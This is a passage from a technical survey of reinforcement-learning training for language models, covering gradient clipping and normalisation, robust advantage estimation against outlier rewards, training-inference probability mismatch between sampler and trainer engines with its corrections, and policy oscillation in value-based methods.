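In practice, trainers use small, fixed clipping thresholds instead of the large, growing ones in the theory. In *From Gradient Clipping to Normalization for Heavy Tailed SGD*, Hübler, Fatkhullin and He (2024) tuned the threshold on two language-modelling datasets and found that 0.25 and 0.15 worked best. The share of clipped gradients rose during training until the method clipped at every step, whereas in the theory clipping becomes rarer.

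A method that clips every gradient to the same length is normalised SGD:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta\,\frac{g_k}{\lVert g_k\rVert}$$

Every step of normalised SGD has length $\eta$, so an outlier can change a step's direction but not its length. Over five runs on each dataset, normalised SGD reached a similar training loss to clipped SGD, and it has one fewer setting to tune.

Gradients need some averaging before they are normalised. In the example of the robot that falls, 63 of the 64 gradients are +1 and one is −100, so normalising single gradients moves the parameters the wrong way 63 times out of 64. If the trainer first averages 1,000 gradients from the same mixture, only about one step in 20 goes the wrong way. Hübler and colleagues prove convergence with either large batches or momentum, which is a running average of past gradients. With well-chosen settings, the number of samples matches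 the lower bound of Zhang and colleagues in every parameter. With settings chosen without knowing $p$, $\sigma$ and $L$, the method still converges, but more slowly. At $p$ = 1.5, halving the gradient then takes 64 times as many samples, the same factor as for plain SGD. For the large-batch version, they also prove that the number of samples needed grows only logarithmically as the allowed failure rate shrinks, but they could not extend this proof to momentum.

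Most language models are trained with Adam, which also rescales each parameter's step according to its past gradients. Fang, Demmel and Lavaei (2026) show in *Why is Normalization Preferred?* that normalising the rescaled step preserves the convergence rates, provided the rescaling factors do not differ too much between directions. They also show that clipping the rescaled step can fail to converge, because the rescaling and the gradient depend on the same random samples.

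Suppose every averaged gradient has size 1 and 95% have the right sign, but the rescaling factor is 100 for the 5% with the wrong sign and 1 for the rest. The wrong steps then total 5 for every 0.95 from the right ones, and clipping at a threshold above 100 doesn't change them. Normalisation makes every step the same length, so 95% of the movement is in the right direction. Clipping at 1 would have the same effect here, but the optimal rates for clipping require thresholds that grow with the length of the run. This is a worst case for clipping after rescaling, whereas trainers commonly clip the gradient before Adam rescales it.

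### Four quantities that trainers clip

In reinforcement learning, clipping can also refer to the importance ratio, the reward or the advantage.

| Clipped quantity | What the limit bounds | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | The length of the gradient passed to the optimiser | How much larger one batch's gradient was than another's |
| Importance ratio | The benefit of changing an action's probability further in the favoured direction | The gradient from actions already past the limit |
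| Reward | The effect of one score on the group's statistics | Differences between scores beyond the limit |
| Advantage | The weight of one action or answer | Differences between advantages beyond the limit |

Gradient-norm clipping usually happens after averaging over the batch, so it doesn't correct the direction if an outlier has skewed it. Suppose 63 gradients have length 1 and point north, and one has length 1,000 and points east. Their average is 0.98 north and 15.6 east. Clipping it to length 1 gives 0.06 north and 1.00 east, so the 63 ordinary samples barely affect the update. The geometric median that Garg and colleagues used in PPO avoids this by limiting the outlier's influence on the average.

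Clipping the ratio leaves some contributions unbounded, as described earlier. Some trainers also bound the ratio itself by truncating it when the sampling and training software compute different probabilities.

Clipping the reward requires knowing which scores are plausible, and it can hide the size of the share trader's ruinous losses. Advantages can be clipped without that knowledge because normalisation has already put them on a common scale. In GRPO, however, an extreme reward has by then distorted the mean and standard deviation used to normalise the whole group's advantages, and clipping them doesn't undo that.

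### One outlier among eight rewards

Suppose GRPO samples eight answers and a faulty reward model scores them 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.6 and 100. The mean is 12.8 and the standard deviation is 33.0. The last answer gets an advantage of only 2.65, but the other seven get advantages between −0.39 and −0.37, so the real differences between them almost vanish. If the last score were 0.7 instead of 100, the gap in advantage between the answers scoring 0 and 0.6 would be 2.62 instead of 0.02.

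*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves that if one reward in any group of $G$ grows without limit, its advantage approaches $\sqrt{G-1}$ and all the others approach $-1/\sqrt{G-1}$. For eight answers these limits are 2.65 and −0.38, so a score of a million does hardly more harm than a score of 100.

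Replacing the mean with a robust centre, such as the median, does not solve the problem. Li and colleagues show that if the spread still includes the outlier, the other advantages shrink to zero, and if it excludes the outlier, the outlier's own advantage has no limit. Their solution is to pass each reward's distance $u$ from the centre through a bounded function before computing the spread:

$$\chi_\kappa(u) = \frac{u}{\sqrt{1+(u/\kappa)^2}}$$

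Small distances hardly change, and no result can exceed $\kappa$. The table shows the effect of several remedies on the eight rewards. The robust spread is the median absolute deviation, the median distance from the centre.

| Treatment | Score 0 | Score 0.6 | Last answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outlier (last score 0.7) | −1.53 | +1.09 | +1.53 |
| Ordinary GRPO | −0.39 | −0.37 | +2.65 |
| Advantages clipped at 1 | −0.39 | −0.37 | +1.00 |
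| Rewards clipped at 1 | −1.30 | +0.71 | +2.06 |
| Median, ordinary spread | −0.01 | +0.01 | +2.83 |
| Median, robust spread | −1.75 | +1.25 | +498 |
| Median, bounded function with $\kappa$ = 1 | −0.83 | +0.61 | +2.50 |

Under ordinary GRPO, the answer scoring 0.6 gets a negative advantage, even though it is the best of the seven correctly graded answers. The bounded function makes its advantage positive again and restores a little over half of the gap in advantage between answers scoring 0 and 0.6. The misgraded answer still gets the largest advantage in every row.

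### Robust statistics for rewards and ratios

The full method of Li and colleagues, RoVR-GSPO, builds on GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation), a variant of GRPO that gives each answer a single importance ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios. It computes the advantages in four steps:

1. Split the group's rewards into blocks of nearly equal size and find a centre for each block by minimising the sum of $\sqrt{1+(r-c)^2}$ over its rewards $r$. This penalises small distances from the centre $c$ roughly by their square and large ones in proportion to their size.
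2. Combine the block centres by starting from their median and correcting it according to how many centres lie below each of several quantiles. On clean data with many blocks and nine quantiles, this combination has about 7% more variance than averaging the centres, compared with 57% for the median alone.
3. Subtract the combined centre from each reward and apply the bounded function.
4. Divide by the root mean square of the results.

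A smooth version of the same procedure replaces the average of the token log-ratios, so a few extreme tokens cannot change the weight of a whole answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting weight is no longer the true importance ratio.

A test of the reward side shifted one reward in each of 5,000 saved groups of 16 answers by 16 times the standard deviation of all rewards. Ordinary normalisation kept 3.6% of the original differences between the advantages of the other 15 answers. A robust centre alone kept 3.5%, and adding the bounded function raised this to 52%. These errors are very large, since even a shift of four standard deviations was about 28 times the typical spread within a group. The test does not show how often a real reward model makes such errors.

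Li and colleagues also trained two models on 7,500 mathematics problems, with three runs per setting. The table gives the average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Model | Training reward | GSPO | RoVR-GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Answer verifier | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Learned reward model | 38.9% | 42.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Answer verifier | 63.4% | 64.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Learned reward model | 62.8% | 64.7% |

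The larger gains with the learned reward model fit the theory, because a verifier's scores are bounded and cannot include a reward of 100. But changing the advantages contributes less than this suggests. For Qwen3 with the learned reward model, changing only the advantages gained 1.0 point, changing only the ratios gained 2.2, and changing both gained 4.0. About 70% of the combined gain comes from AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, which have only 30 and 40 problems. That share amounts to an average of two more problems solved on AIME and three more on AMC.

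Protecting against both a corrupted block and a single outlier inside a good block requires at least three blocks of three answers, so the group needs at least nine. A group of eight can be protected against either fault, but not both.

### When the outlier is the best answer

A bounded function treats a real breakthrough in the same way as a grading error. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, start from the opposite assumption, that rewards are accurate and that a rare high one is what the policy most needs to learn from. For rewards between 0 and 1, their method, TailRL, maximises

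$$J(\theta) = \int_0^1 \log P_\theta(r > \tau)\,d\tau$$

Without the logarithm, this integral would be the ordinary expected reward. The logarithm divides the gradient at each threshold $\tau$ by the probability of exceeding it, so thresholds the policy rarely exceeds get the most weight.

To estimate the gradient, the trainer divides one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the sampled answers whose rewards exceed it. Suppose the task is to speed up a program and the reward is the speed-up, or 0 if the program no longer works. Of eight attempts, one is broken, six are copies of the original with a reward of 1, and one runs three times as fast, for a reward of 3. Seven attempts share the credit for thresholds from 0 to 1, so each gets 1/7. The fast program alone gets the credit from 1 to 3, which brings its total to 2.14. It therefore gets 15 times the credit of a copy for three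 times the reward. The trainer then subtracts the group's average credit from each attempt's total.

If the fast program ran 30 times as fast, its weight before this subtraction would rise to 29.1. With the bounded function from the previous table, its advantage would rise only from 2.22 to 2.31.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues ran this task with Qwen3-1.7B on C++ programs, using 16 attempts per program and three runs per method. At the start, 74.4% of attempts were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. They compared TailRL with GRPO and with RLOO, which scores each answer against the average of the others without dividing by the spread. GRPO and RLOO both learned to copy the original program. More than 98% of their attempts were correct, but the best of 1,024 attempts had an average speed-up of only 0.98 for GRPO and 0.96 for RLOO. With TailRL, that average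 was 7.7, although single attempts were correct less often.

Copying earns a reward of 1 per attempt, while TailRL's policy reached a mean of 2.92, so GRPO and RLOO failed to maximise expected reward, which is their own objective. This is probably because their samples contained few fast programs. If every program were equally hard to improve, only about 29% of the initial groups would contain at least one fast program, and a policy that nearly always copies stops producing them.

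Results on a maze task support the same conclusion. TailRL learned from starting policies that found the shortest path in as few as one attempt in 10,000, while GRPO and RLOO did not learn reliably from them. The differences narrowed when the starting policy succeeded more often.

These results depend on accurate rewards. Ramasubramanian and colleagues measured running times in a simulator so that timing noise could not produce false speed-ups. With a faulty timer, TailRL would give its largest weights to the timer's worst errors. A trainer cannot tell from a reward's size alone whether it is an error, so a trainer who expects both errors and breakthroughs has to check the extreme scores separately, for example by running the program again.

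### What truncated averages guarantee

When extreme rewards recur, the trainer can compromise by raising the threshold as data accumulates. The trainer truncates early outliers but eventually counts them in full. In the share-trading example, the average includes the whole loss of 1,000 once the threshold exceeds 1,000.

The guarantee follows from the same trade-off between bias and variance as for gradients. For $n$ independent rewards with a finite moment of order $p$, the best threshold is proportional to $n^{1/p}$, and the error of the truncated average shrinks as $n^{-(p-1)/p}$. At $p = 1.5$ this is again the cube-root rate, so the typical error falls no faster than that of an ordinary average, but the truncated average is more reliable. If rewards follow a power law of index 1.5, reducing the chance of a given large error from 10% to 0.1% takes about 10,000 times as many rewards with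 an ordinary average but about three times as many with a truncated one, because the number of rewards the truncated average needs grows with the logarithm of the inverse failure rate.

This also determines how much data it takes to find the better of two actions. If their mean rewards differ by $\Delta$, the number of samples needed is proportional to $\Delta^{-p/(p-1)}$. Halving the difference therefore takes four times as many samples when the variance is finite ($p = 2$) and eight times as many when $p = 1.5$. Hübler and colleagues cite two papers that use clipping in such problems. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2013) apply it to bandits, where a learner repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown mean rewards, and Cayci and Eryilmaz (2024) apply it to learning value estimates.

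The calculation assumes that each action's rewards keep the same distribution, but a language model's answers change with every update. GRPO's groups of eight or sixteen are also too small for a rising threshold, so a trainer would have to pool rewards over many batches. Averaging, truncated or not, does not remove systematic errors.

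## How small probability mismatches collapse language-model training

Training can collapse even when every reward is correct. Policy-gradient methods assume that the policy being trained generated the answers in the batch. But in most language-model training, one program generates the answers and another computes the gradients, and the two give slightly different probabilities to the same token. Engineers call this difference training-inference mismatch.

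### Why two engines with equal weights disagree

A language model generates one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. Inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang speed this up by generating many answers at once, often with numbers stored at low precision. A training engine such as FSDP or Megatron computes gradients by processing all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel, usually at higher precision. Reinforcement learning uses both engines, so the trainer copies its weights to the inference engine (the sampler), which generates the next batch of answers.

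The same weights can produce different probabilities because computers round their results. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, cannot represent 257, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding 256 gives 258. The engines add the same numbers in different orders, so their rounding errors differ, and these errors pass through every layer of the network.

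Most of the resulting differences are tiny, but a few are not. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B in which both engines used the same BF16 weights. After "The problem states", the sampler's most likely next word was "that", while the trainer assigned a 56% probability to a colon and a line break.

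Mixture-of-experts models make the disagreement worse. In many of their layers, a router scores subnetworks, called experts, and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts score 0.5001 and 0.4999, a rounding error can change which one is chosen, so the token passes through different weights. In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the engines' logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, the differences were as small as rounding would produce. In a mixture-of-experts model, most were also close to zero, but the rest formed a heavy tail, which grew heavier when the engines chose different experts in more layers.

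The errors also do not average out over a batch, because a rounding error that raises a rare token's probability in the sampler also makes the token more likely to appear in the data. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) derive this bias for small random errors in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*. When a rare token appears in a batch, the sampler's probability for it tends to be higher than the trainer's. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a technical report on a multimodal model from the Chinese company Meituan, describes extreme cases in which the sampler gave a token a probability above 0.4 and the trainer gave it as little as 0.01.

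### From log-odds to the ratio between the engines

Let $p$ be the trainer's probability for a sampled token and $q$ the sampler's, both with the same weights. The ratio between the engines is $k = p/q$, and weighting the token by $k$ would correct for the difference at that position. Yu and colleagues measure the disagreement itself as a displacement in log-odds:

$$d = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

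Taking the exponential of both sides and multiplying by $1-p$ gives

$$(1-p)\,e^d = \frac{p(1-q)}{q} = \frac{p}{q} - p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = p + (1-p)\,e^d$$

The same displacement therefore changes the ratio much more when the trainer gives the token a low probability. With $d = 3$, the ratio is 1.2 for a token at 99% and 18 for one at 10%. Yu and colleagues found that the spread of $d$ changed by less than a factor of two while $1-p$ varied over six orders of magnitude, so $d$ hardly depends on the trainer's confidence. A large ratio may therefore mean only that the token was uncertain.

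The identity also shows that $k$ can grow without limit but never falls below $p$. On a trained mixture-of-experts model, $e^d$ averaged 7.07 and its square averaged 9.2 million. Much of the size of these averages comes from tokens for which $p$ is so close to 1 that the factor $1-p$ almost cancels $e^d$. The quantity that enters the ratio, $(1-p)e^d$, averaged 0.16, and its square averaged 22.9.

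Exact correction is still very noisy. Yu and colleagues' bound on its error is more than twenty times the variance bound without correction. The effective sample size, calculated as 1 divided by the average squared ratio when the ratios average 1, is only about 4% of the batch. These averages depend on a few extreme tokens, so another sample could give quite different values.

### Numerical discrepancy and policy lag

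A second gap opens when the sampler's weights are out of date. In asynchronous training, the sampler keeps writing while the trainer updates, so that neither has to wait. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two gaps with one extra calculation, the trainer's probability at the sampler's old weights:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{q} = \underbrace{\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{\ln\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}$$

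In their experiments, a sampler with 8-bit weights had a numerical discrepancy from the trainer of about 0.02 nats per token throughout training. On long answers this added up to 8.9 nats, so the two engines' probabilities for the whole answer differed by a factor of about 7,300. Discrepancies this large are why few trainers weight whole answers by their exact probability ratio. The policy lag began near zero and grew a hundredfold, because every update moved the trainer further from the sampler.

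### Whether the numerical discrepancy alone causes collapse

Collapses have many possible causes, so seeing mismatch and collapse together doesn't show which came first. To find out, the zero-mismatch study used VeXact, a slower inference engine whose probabilities match the training system's to the last bit. VeXact uses the training system's model code and always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size.

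The cleanest comparison uses REINFORCE with one update per batch, which rules out policy lag. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, improved at first with the ordinary vLLM sampler, but after step 280 its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its validation reward from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the same model kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and a validation reward of 0.534. The dense Qwen3-1.7B was also much more stable with VeXact. These results are good evidence that numerical discrepancy can cause a collapse by itself, though other collapses may have other causes.

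GRPO's clipping did not prevent the problem. In one common set-up, the trainer recomputes the old probabilities with its own engine and uses them in the importance ratio, so the ratio is exactly 1 at the first update, however far the sampler's probabilities are from the trainer's. With this set-up, Qwen3-1.7B's training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. When the ratio used the sampler's own probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.4 but stayed above zero. With VeXact, it stayed around 0.93. The three set-ups ranked in the same order with other random seeds, another dataset and a Llama model.

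The estimated KL divergence between the new and old policies, the usual warning sign, did not reveal the problem either. With recomputed probabilities, it stayed close to its VeXact value for the first 700 steps, while the reward was already falling.

### Drift from a constant discrepancy

In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, Marek and Ryabinin (2026) attribute most of the instability to a bias they call drift. Suppose only two tokens, A and B, can come next, and the trainer gives A a probability of 25% while the sampler gives it 30%. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to A's log-odds is 0.75 when A is sampled and −0.25 when B is sampled. Over the trainer's own samples, the average gradient is 0.25 × 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0, so if both tokens have the same advantage, the policy does not change on average.

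With the sampler's tokens, the average is 0.30 × 0.75 − 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.05. An advantage of +1 for both tokens now raises A's probability towards the sampler's value, and an advantage of −1 for both lowers it, away from the sampler's value, even though neither token is better than the other.

GRPO's advantages average to zero over a group of answers, but not at each point within an answer. After a mistake in a proof, most continuations fail, so the expected advantage is negative whichever token comes next, while it is positive when the answer is on track to be correct. When the sampler receives the new weights, its probabilities move with the trainer's, so the gap between them remains and can push the weights in the same direction at every step.

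Score centering subtracts the sampler's average gradient, 0.05 in the example, which leaves 0.70 for A and −0.30 for B. These values again average to zero under the sampler's probabilities. Marek and Ryabinin tested models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. Under mild quantisation (storing numbers with fewer bits), uncorrected training was stable for 800 steps and performed about as well as training with any correction. As quantisation became more severe, score centering began to outperform truncated importance ratios.

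### The feedback loop from policy lag

Centering does not remove the bias from sampling with old weights. Suppose token A earns +1 and token B earns −1, and an outdated sampler still draws each half of the time, although the trainer has already cut B's probability to 10%. The average gradient on A's logit would be 0.18 if the samples came from the trainer's current policy. The outdated sampler instead gives 0.5 × 1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (−1) × (−0.9) = 0.5, the same as when both tokens were equally likely. Once B's probability is down to 1%, the correct gradient is 0.02, but the stale one is still 0.5.

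The oversized update increases the lag, which makes the next update even more oversized. The update in this example has the right direction, but it also changes parameters that the network uses for many other tokens. Centering has no effect here because the average advantage under the sampler is already zero, so there is no drift to remove. Weighting by the ratio, which is 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B, brings the gradient back to 0.18.

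Li, Zhou and Lan write the loop for a whole network. Let $\Delta_n$ be the total change in the parameters since the sampler last received them, $g_n$ the correct gradient and $b_n$ the bias that remains after correction:

$$\Delta_{n+1} = \Delta_n + \eta\,(g_n + b_n), \qquad b_n \approx -M\Delta_n$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $M$ is a matrix that depends on the correction. In any direction where $M$ has a negative eigenvalue $-c$, each step multiplies the part of $\Delta$ that comes from the bias by $1+\eta c$, so that part grows exponentially until the trainer copies its weights to the sampler.

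They tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The stale sampler kept its initial weights for all 40 steps. Under score centering, the measured bias grew in proportion to the length of $\Delta$ and reached 2.5 times the sampling noise, while under ratio weighting it stayed within the noise. The extra distance the score-centred policy travelled also contained a term that grew with the square of $\eta n$, as expected from the loop, whereas a constant bias would have added only a linear term.

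### Which correction suits which source

The table shows the results for Qwen3-0.6B after 40 steps, averaged over three runs. Deviation is the KL divergence from a model trained without mismatch, divided by the KL divergence between two such models. Accuracy was 8.2% before training and 46.5% after training without mismatch.

| Correction | Quantised sampler: deviation | Accuracy | Stale sampler: deviation | Accuracy |
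|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 26.4% | 345 | 0.2% |
| PPO clipping | 14.3 | 26.2% | 699 | 0.0% |
| Truncated ratio | 0.74 | 43.2% | 4.5 | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 0.80 | 46.5% | 31.7 | 12.2% |
| Truncated ratio and centering | 1.11 | 46.0% | 2.1 | 32.0% |

Centering is enough to handle the constant discrepancy, but the growing lag requires a probability ratio. PPO clipping did so badly with the stale sampler partly because these runs compared each new policy with the trainer's policy just before the batch, so the ratio did not include the accumulated lag. Marek and Ryabinin found that PPO could train with a stale sampler, and Li, Zhou and Lan attributed the difference in results to this choice of reference policy.

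Ratio weighting works only while the ratios stay fairly close together. On Qwen3-1.7B, the effective sample size fell below one half at step 11, and the ratio-weighted policy began to diverge from the policy trained without mismatch at the same step. By step 30 the deviation was 152. At step 40 the model solved 0.5% of the test problems, compared with 33.4% before training. If the log-ratios had been normally distributed, the effective sample size would have reached one half at step 14, but a few extreme ratios reduced it sooner, as with the robot policies discussed earlier.

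One remedy is to resynchronise by copying the trainer's weights to the sampler whenever the effective sample size falls below one half. With ratio weighting, this lowered the final deviation from 115 to 2.6, but one of three runs still collapsed. Li, Zhou and Lan propose DLC, which centres the numerical discrepancy, clips the ratio that comes from the lag, and resynchronises at the same threshold. DLC reached 51.9%, compared with 57.6% without mismatch, and needed one resynchronisation per run.

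Without resynchronisation, two of the three DLC runs fell below their starting accuracy and produced answers of about 26 tokens. This failure didn't show in the deviation, which is a comparison of the models only on texts that the initial model generated. The trained policy had shifted its probability to texts that the stale sampler almost never produces. A KL measurement also looked normal during a failure in the zero-mismatch study.

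All these runs are short and use small models and one kind of puzzle. A sampler that never receives new weights is also an extreme case. When the sampler lagged by at most four updates on Qwen3-1.7B, plain ratio weighting scored 52.9%, DLC 55.9% and training without mismatch 56.8%, in one run each. On Qwen3-8B with the sampler that was never updated, again in single runs, ratio weighting reached 51.0% and DLC 49.6%. Score centering reached 51.4% despite a deviation of 89, so a large deviation does not always mean poor accuracy.

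DLC was also slow, at 113 seconds per step. Training with fresh weights at every step took 50 seconds and gave better results, so the stale sampler saved no time at this scale.

### Truncation, masks and calibrated caps

Truncation replaces the ratio $k$ with $\min(k, C)$, where $C$ is often 2. IcePop, a masking method, gives a token zero weight if its ratio lies outside a fixed interval. Both act mostly on uncertain tokens, where ordinary displacements produce large ratios.

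Yu and colleagues limit the displacement instead. If $e^d$ may not exceed $1+\lambda$, the identity gives the cap

$$k \le p + (1-p)(1+\lambda) = 1 + \lambda(1-p)$$

With their setting of $\lambda = 2.3$, the cap is close to 1 for a nearly certain token and 3.3 for a very unlikely one. The table applies the three rules to the two tokens with $d = 3$ and to a token like those in LongCat-Next. The masking interval, 0.5 to 5, is only an example.

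| Trainer's $p$ | Sampler's $q$ | Exact ratio | Truncated at 2 | Masked | Calibrated cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.0055 | 18.2 | 2 | 0 | 3.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |

Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K, with three runs per method. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

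| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact ratio | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Truncated at 2 | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| IcePop | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Calibrated cap | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

The calibrated cap ranked first on every model, but on the first two its lead over IcePop was within about one standard deviation across runs. Uncorrected training also improved all three models, so these results show small gains in accuracy and provide little evidence about preventing collapse.

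A badly placed limit can do more damage than the mismatch. Truncating at 1.13 affected about as many tokens as the calibrated cap, yet Qwen1.5-MoE's average fell to 8.9%. Raising small ratios to at least $(1+p)/2$ brought it down to 6.0%. For the LongCat-Next token, that rule would raise the weight from 0.025 to 0.505, giving about twenty times as much weight to a token to which the trainer assigns almost no probability.

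### Reducing the gap instead of correcting it

The numerical discrepancy would disappear if both engines did the same arithmetic. VeXact shows that this is possible, but it requires fixing the order of additions, which rules out many of the optimizations that make inference fast.

An easier step is to run both engines in FP16, which rounds eight times as finely as BF16 but covers a narrower range. In Yu and colleagues' tests, this added less than 0.3 points on every model. One reason may be that finer rounding makes expert swaps rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Routing replay addresses the swaps directly by recording which experts the sampler used for each token and having the trainer use the same ones. Yu and colleagues describe it as complementary to their cap but did not include it in their comparison.

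*Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* removes the rarest tokens from both engines. At each position, the policy can choose only tokens at least $e^{-13}$ (about 2.3 millionths) times as likely as the top token. The rationale is that if no logit differs by more than $\epsilon$, the log-probability of a token with probability $p$ differs by at most about $2\epsilon(1-p)$, so the error can be largest for rare tokens. A small $\epsilon$ is unrealistic for mixture-of-experts models because of their heavy tail.

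In the paper's test on Qwen3-14B-Base, uncorrected training collapsed early, while pruning kept the KL divergence between the engines stable. On AIME 2025, pruning combined with masking scored 26.55% above the uncorrected run's best result, but that result was easy to beat because the run had little time to improve before it collapsed. All the runs, including the uncorrected one, discarded any answer that contained a token with a ratio below 0.0001.

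Pruning changes the objective slightly, and the paper's bound on the change grows with the length of the answer. If pruning removes 0.001% of the probability at each of 16,384 tokens, the bound allows the expected reward (between 0 and 1) to change by up to 0.16.

Smaller update steps can also stabilise training. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) saw Qwen3-4B-Base collapse after about 300 steps, just as the mismatch began to grow. With a tenth of the learning rate, the mismatch stayed low and training continued well past that point, but much more slowly. Their schedule therefore starts at the full rate and uses a sudden increase in answer length, from about 1,000 to over 3,000 tokens, as a warning sign. It sets the decay period to 1.8 times the step at which this increase occurs, then halves the rate once per period until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. This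 stabilised both the 4-billion and the 8-billion-parameter model, though the factor of 1.8 comes from experiments on the same model family.

Li, Zhou and Lan found that numerical discrepancy stays constant, which seems to contradict these results, but their runs ended at step 40, long before the growth seen in *Beyond Precision*. *Beyond Precision* also sums the mismatch over the whole answer, so its measure rises with length even if the gap per token is constant. Length cannot be the only reason for the growth, since the answers grew longer around step 100 and the mismatch grew around step 300. Falling confidence might also contribute, because the same displacement changes the ratio more when tokens are uncertain.

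### Why truncation works in some runs and fails in others

LongCat-Next reports that truncation and masking delayed the failure by only a few steps. In *Beyond Precision*, truncating each token's ratio prevented collapse, but most of the other ratio corrections ended in a worse collapse than no correction. The zero-mismatch study came close to its VeXact results by truncating token ratios and rejecting whole answers with too much accumulated mismatch.

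None of these experiments repeats another's set-up, so any explanation is partly a guess. The most likely explanation is that a token's ratio corrects only for the choice of that token, not for the text that follows. The LongCat-Next token with $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.4$ gets a weight of only 0.025, but the hundreds of tokens after it keep their normal weights, even though the trainer's probabilities would rarely have led to that text. LongCat-Next describes this kind of damage, in which one bad token makes the rest of the answer unreliable. If this explanation is right, truncation should be enough only when such tokens are rare.

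Rejecting whole answers addresses this, provided the rule can detect a single bad token. LongCat-Next warns that averaging over the answer hides such a token. In an answer of 1,000 tokens that otherwise match perfectly, a ratio of 0.025 lowers the geometric mean only to 0.996. The zero-mismatch study summed the mismatch instead of averaging it, so one extreme token could count in full. LongCat-Next instead filters on the absolute difference between $p$ and $q$ for each token. This catches a gap of 0.39 but would probably miss the token with $p = 0.10$ and $q = 0.0055$, whose ratio is 18.

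Other technical reports from 2026 also supplement or replace simple truncation. *s³* (2026), on training groups of cooperating agents, masks extreme ratios with IcePop and adds score centering, because masking introduces a bias that accumulates as drift. Its sampler has 8-bit weights and lags by at most four updates. The report omits centering for a smaller model whose sampler runs in BF16. Yu and colleagues cite the Ling and Ring 2.6 report for KPop, which masks tokens by the KL divergence between the engines' probabilities. According to the zero-mismatch study, DeepSeek-V4's report addresses the arithmetic, with faster versions of the fixed-order calculations that VeXact relies on.

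## Why policies oscillate during training

A policy can switch back and forth forever even if every reward is correct, both engines agree and no sampling noise enters the updates. The simplest cases come from value-based methods, which estimate the total reward the policy can expect from each situation onward (its value) rather than adjusting action probabilities directly. They then take the action with the highest estimated value, called the greedy action.

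### A cycle without noise

Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, give an example with five states, A to E. The policy starts in A and goes either left, through B and then D, or right, through C and then E. Going left earns 0 in total and going right earns 2. The true values are 0 for B, 1 for D, 2 for C and 3 for E.

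The learner cannot store all four values. It has one number, $\theta_1$, for both B and E, and another, $\theta_2$, for both C and D. Training alternates between fitting these numbers to the situations that the current policy visits and making the policy greedy:

1. While the policy goes left, it visits B and D, so the fit gives $\theta_1 = 0$ and $\theta_2 = 1$.
2. C shares its number with D, so C appears to be worth 1 and B appears to be worth 0. The policy switches to the right.
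3. The policy now visits C and E, so the fit gives $\theta_2 = 2$ and $\theta_1 = 3$.
4. B shares its number with E, so B appears to be worth 3 and C appears to be worth 2. The policy switches back to the left.

The cycle never ends, and the policy earns 1 on average, half of what it would earn by always going right. Throughout, the fit is wrong only in situations the policy does not visit, but the greedy step relies on the fit in those situations.

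The line $\theta_1 = \theta_2$ divides the parameter space into two greedy regions. All parameters within a region give the same greedy policy. Each region has a target, the point that training moves towards while the policy stays the same. Here each region's target lies in the other region. The target is (0, 1) for the left region and (3, 2) for the right.

Young and Sutton also rearrange the rewards along the two paths without changing the totals, which moves the targets:

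| Target while going left | Target while going right | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (3, 2) | The policy switches forever |
| (0, −1) | (−1, 2) | The policy keeps whichever direction it starts with |
| (0, −1) | (3, 2) | The policy always ends up going left |

In the last row, both targets lie in the left region, so training settles on the worse policy from any starting point. A run can therefore stop oscillating without having found a good policy.

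Policy-gradient methods are less prone to this problem. Young and Sutton cite a 1998 result by Pendrith and McGarity that the best policy the learner can represent is always a fixed point of training if the gradient comes from complete returns (the total rewards of whole episodes). The result can fail if the gradient relies on learned value estimates. GRPO scores complete answers and has no value network, so it should avoid this kind of cycle, while PPO's value network might still cause one.

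### Chattering

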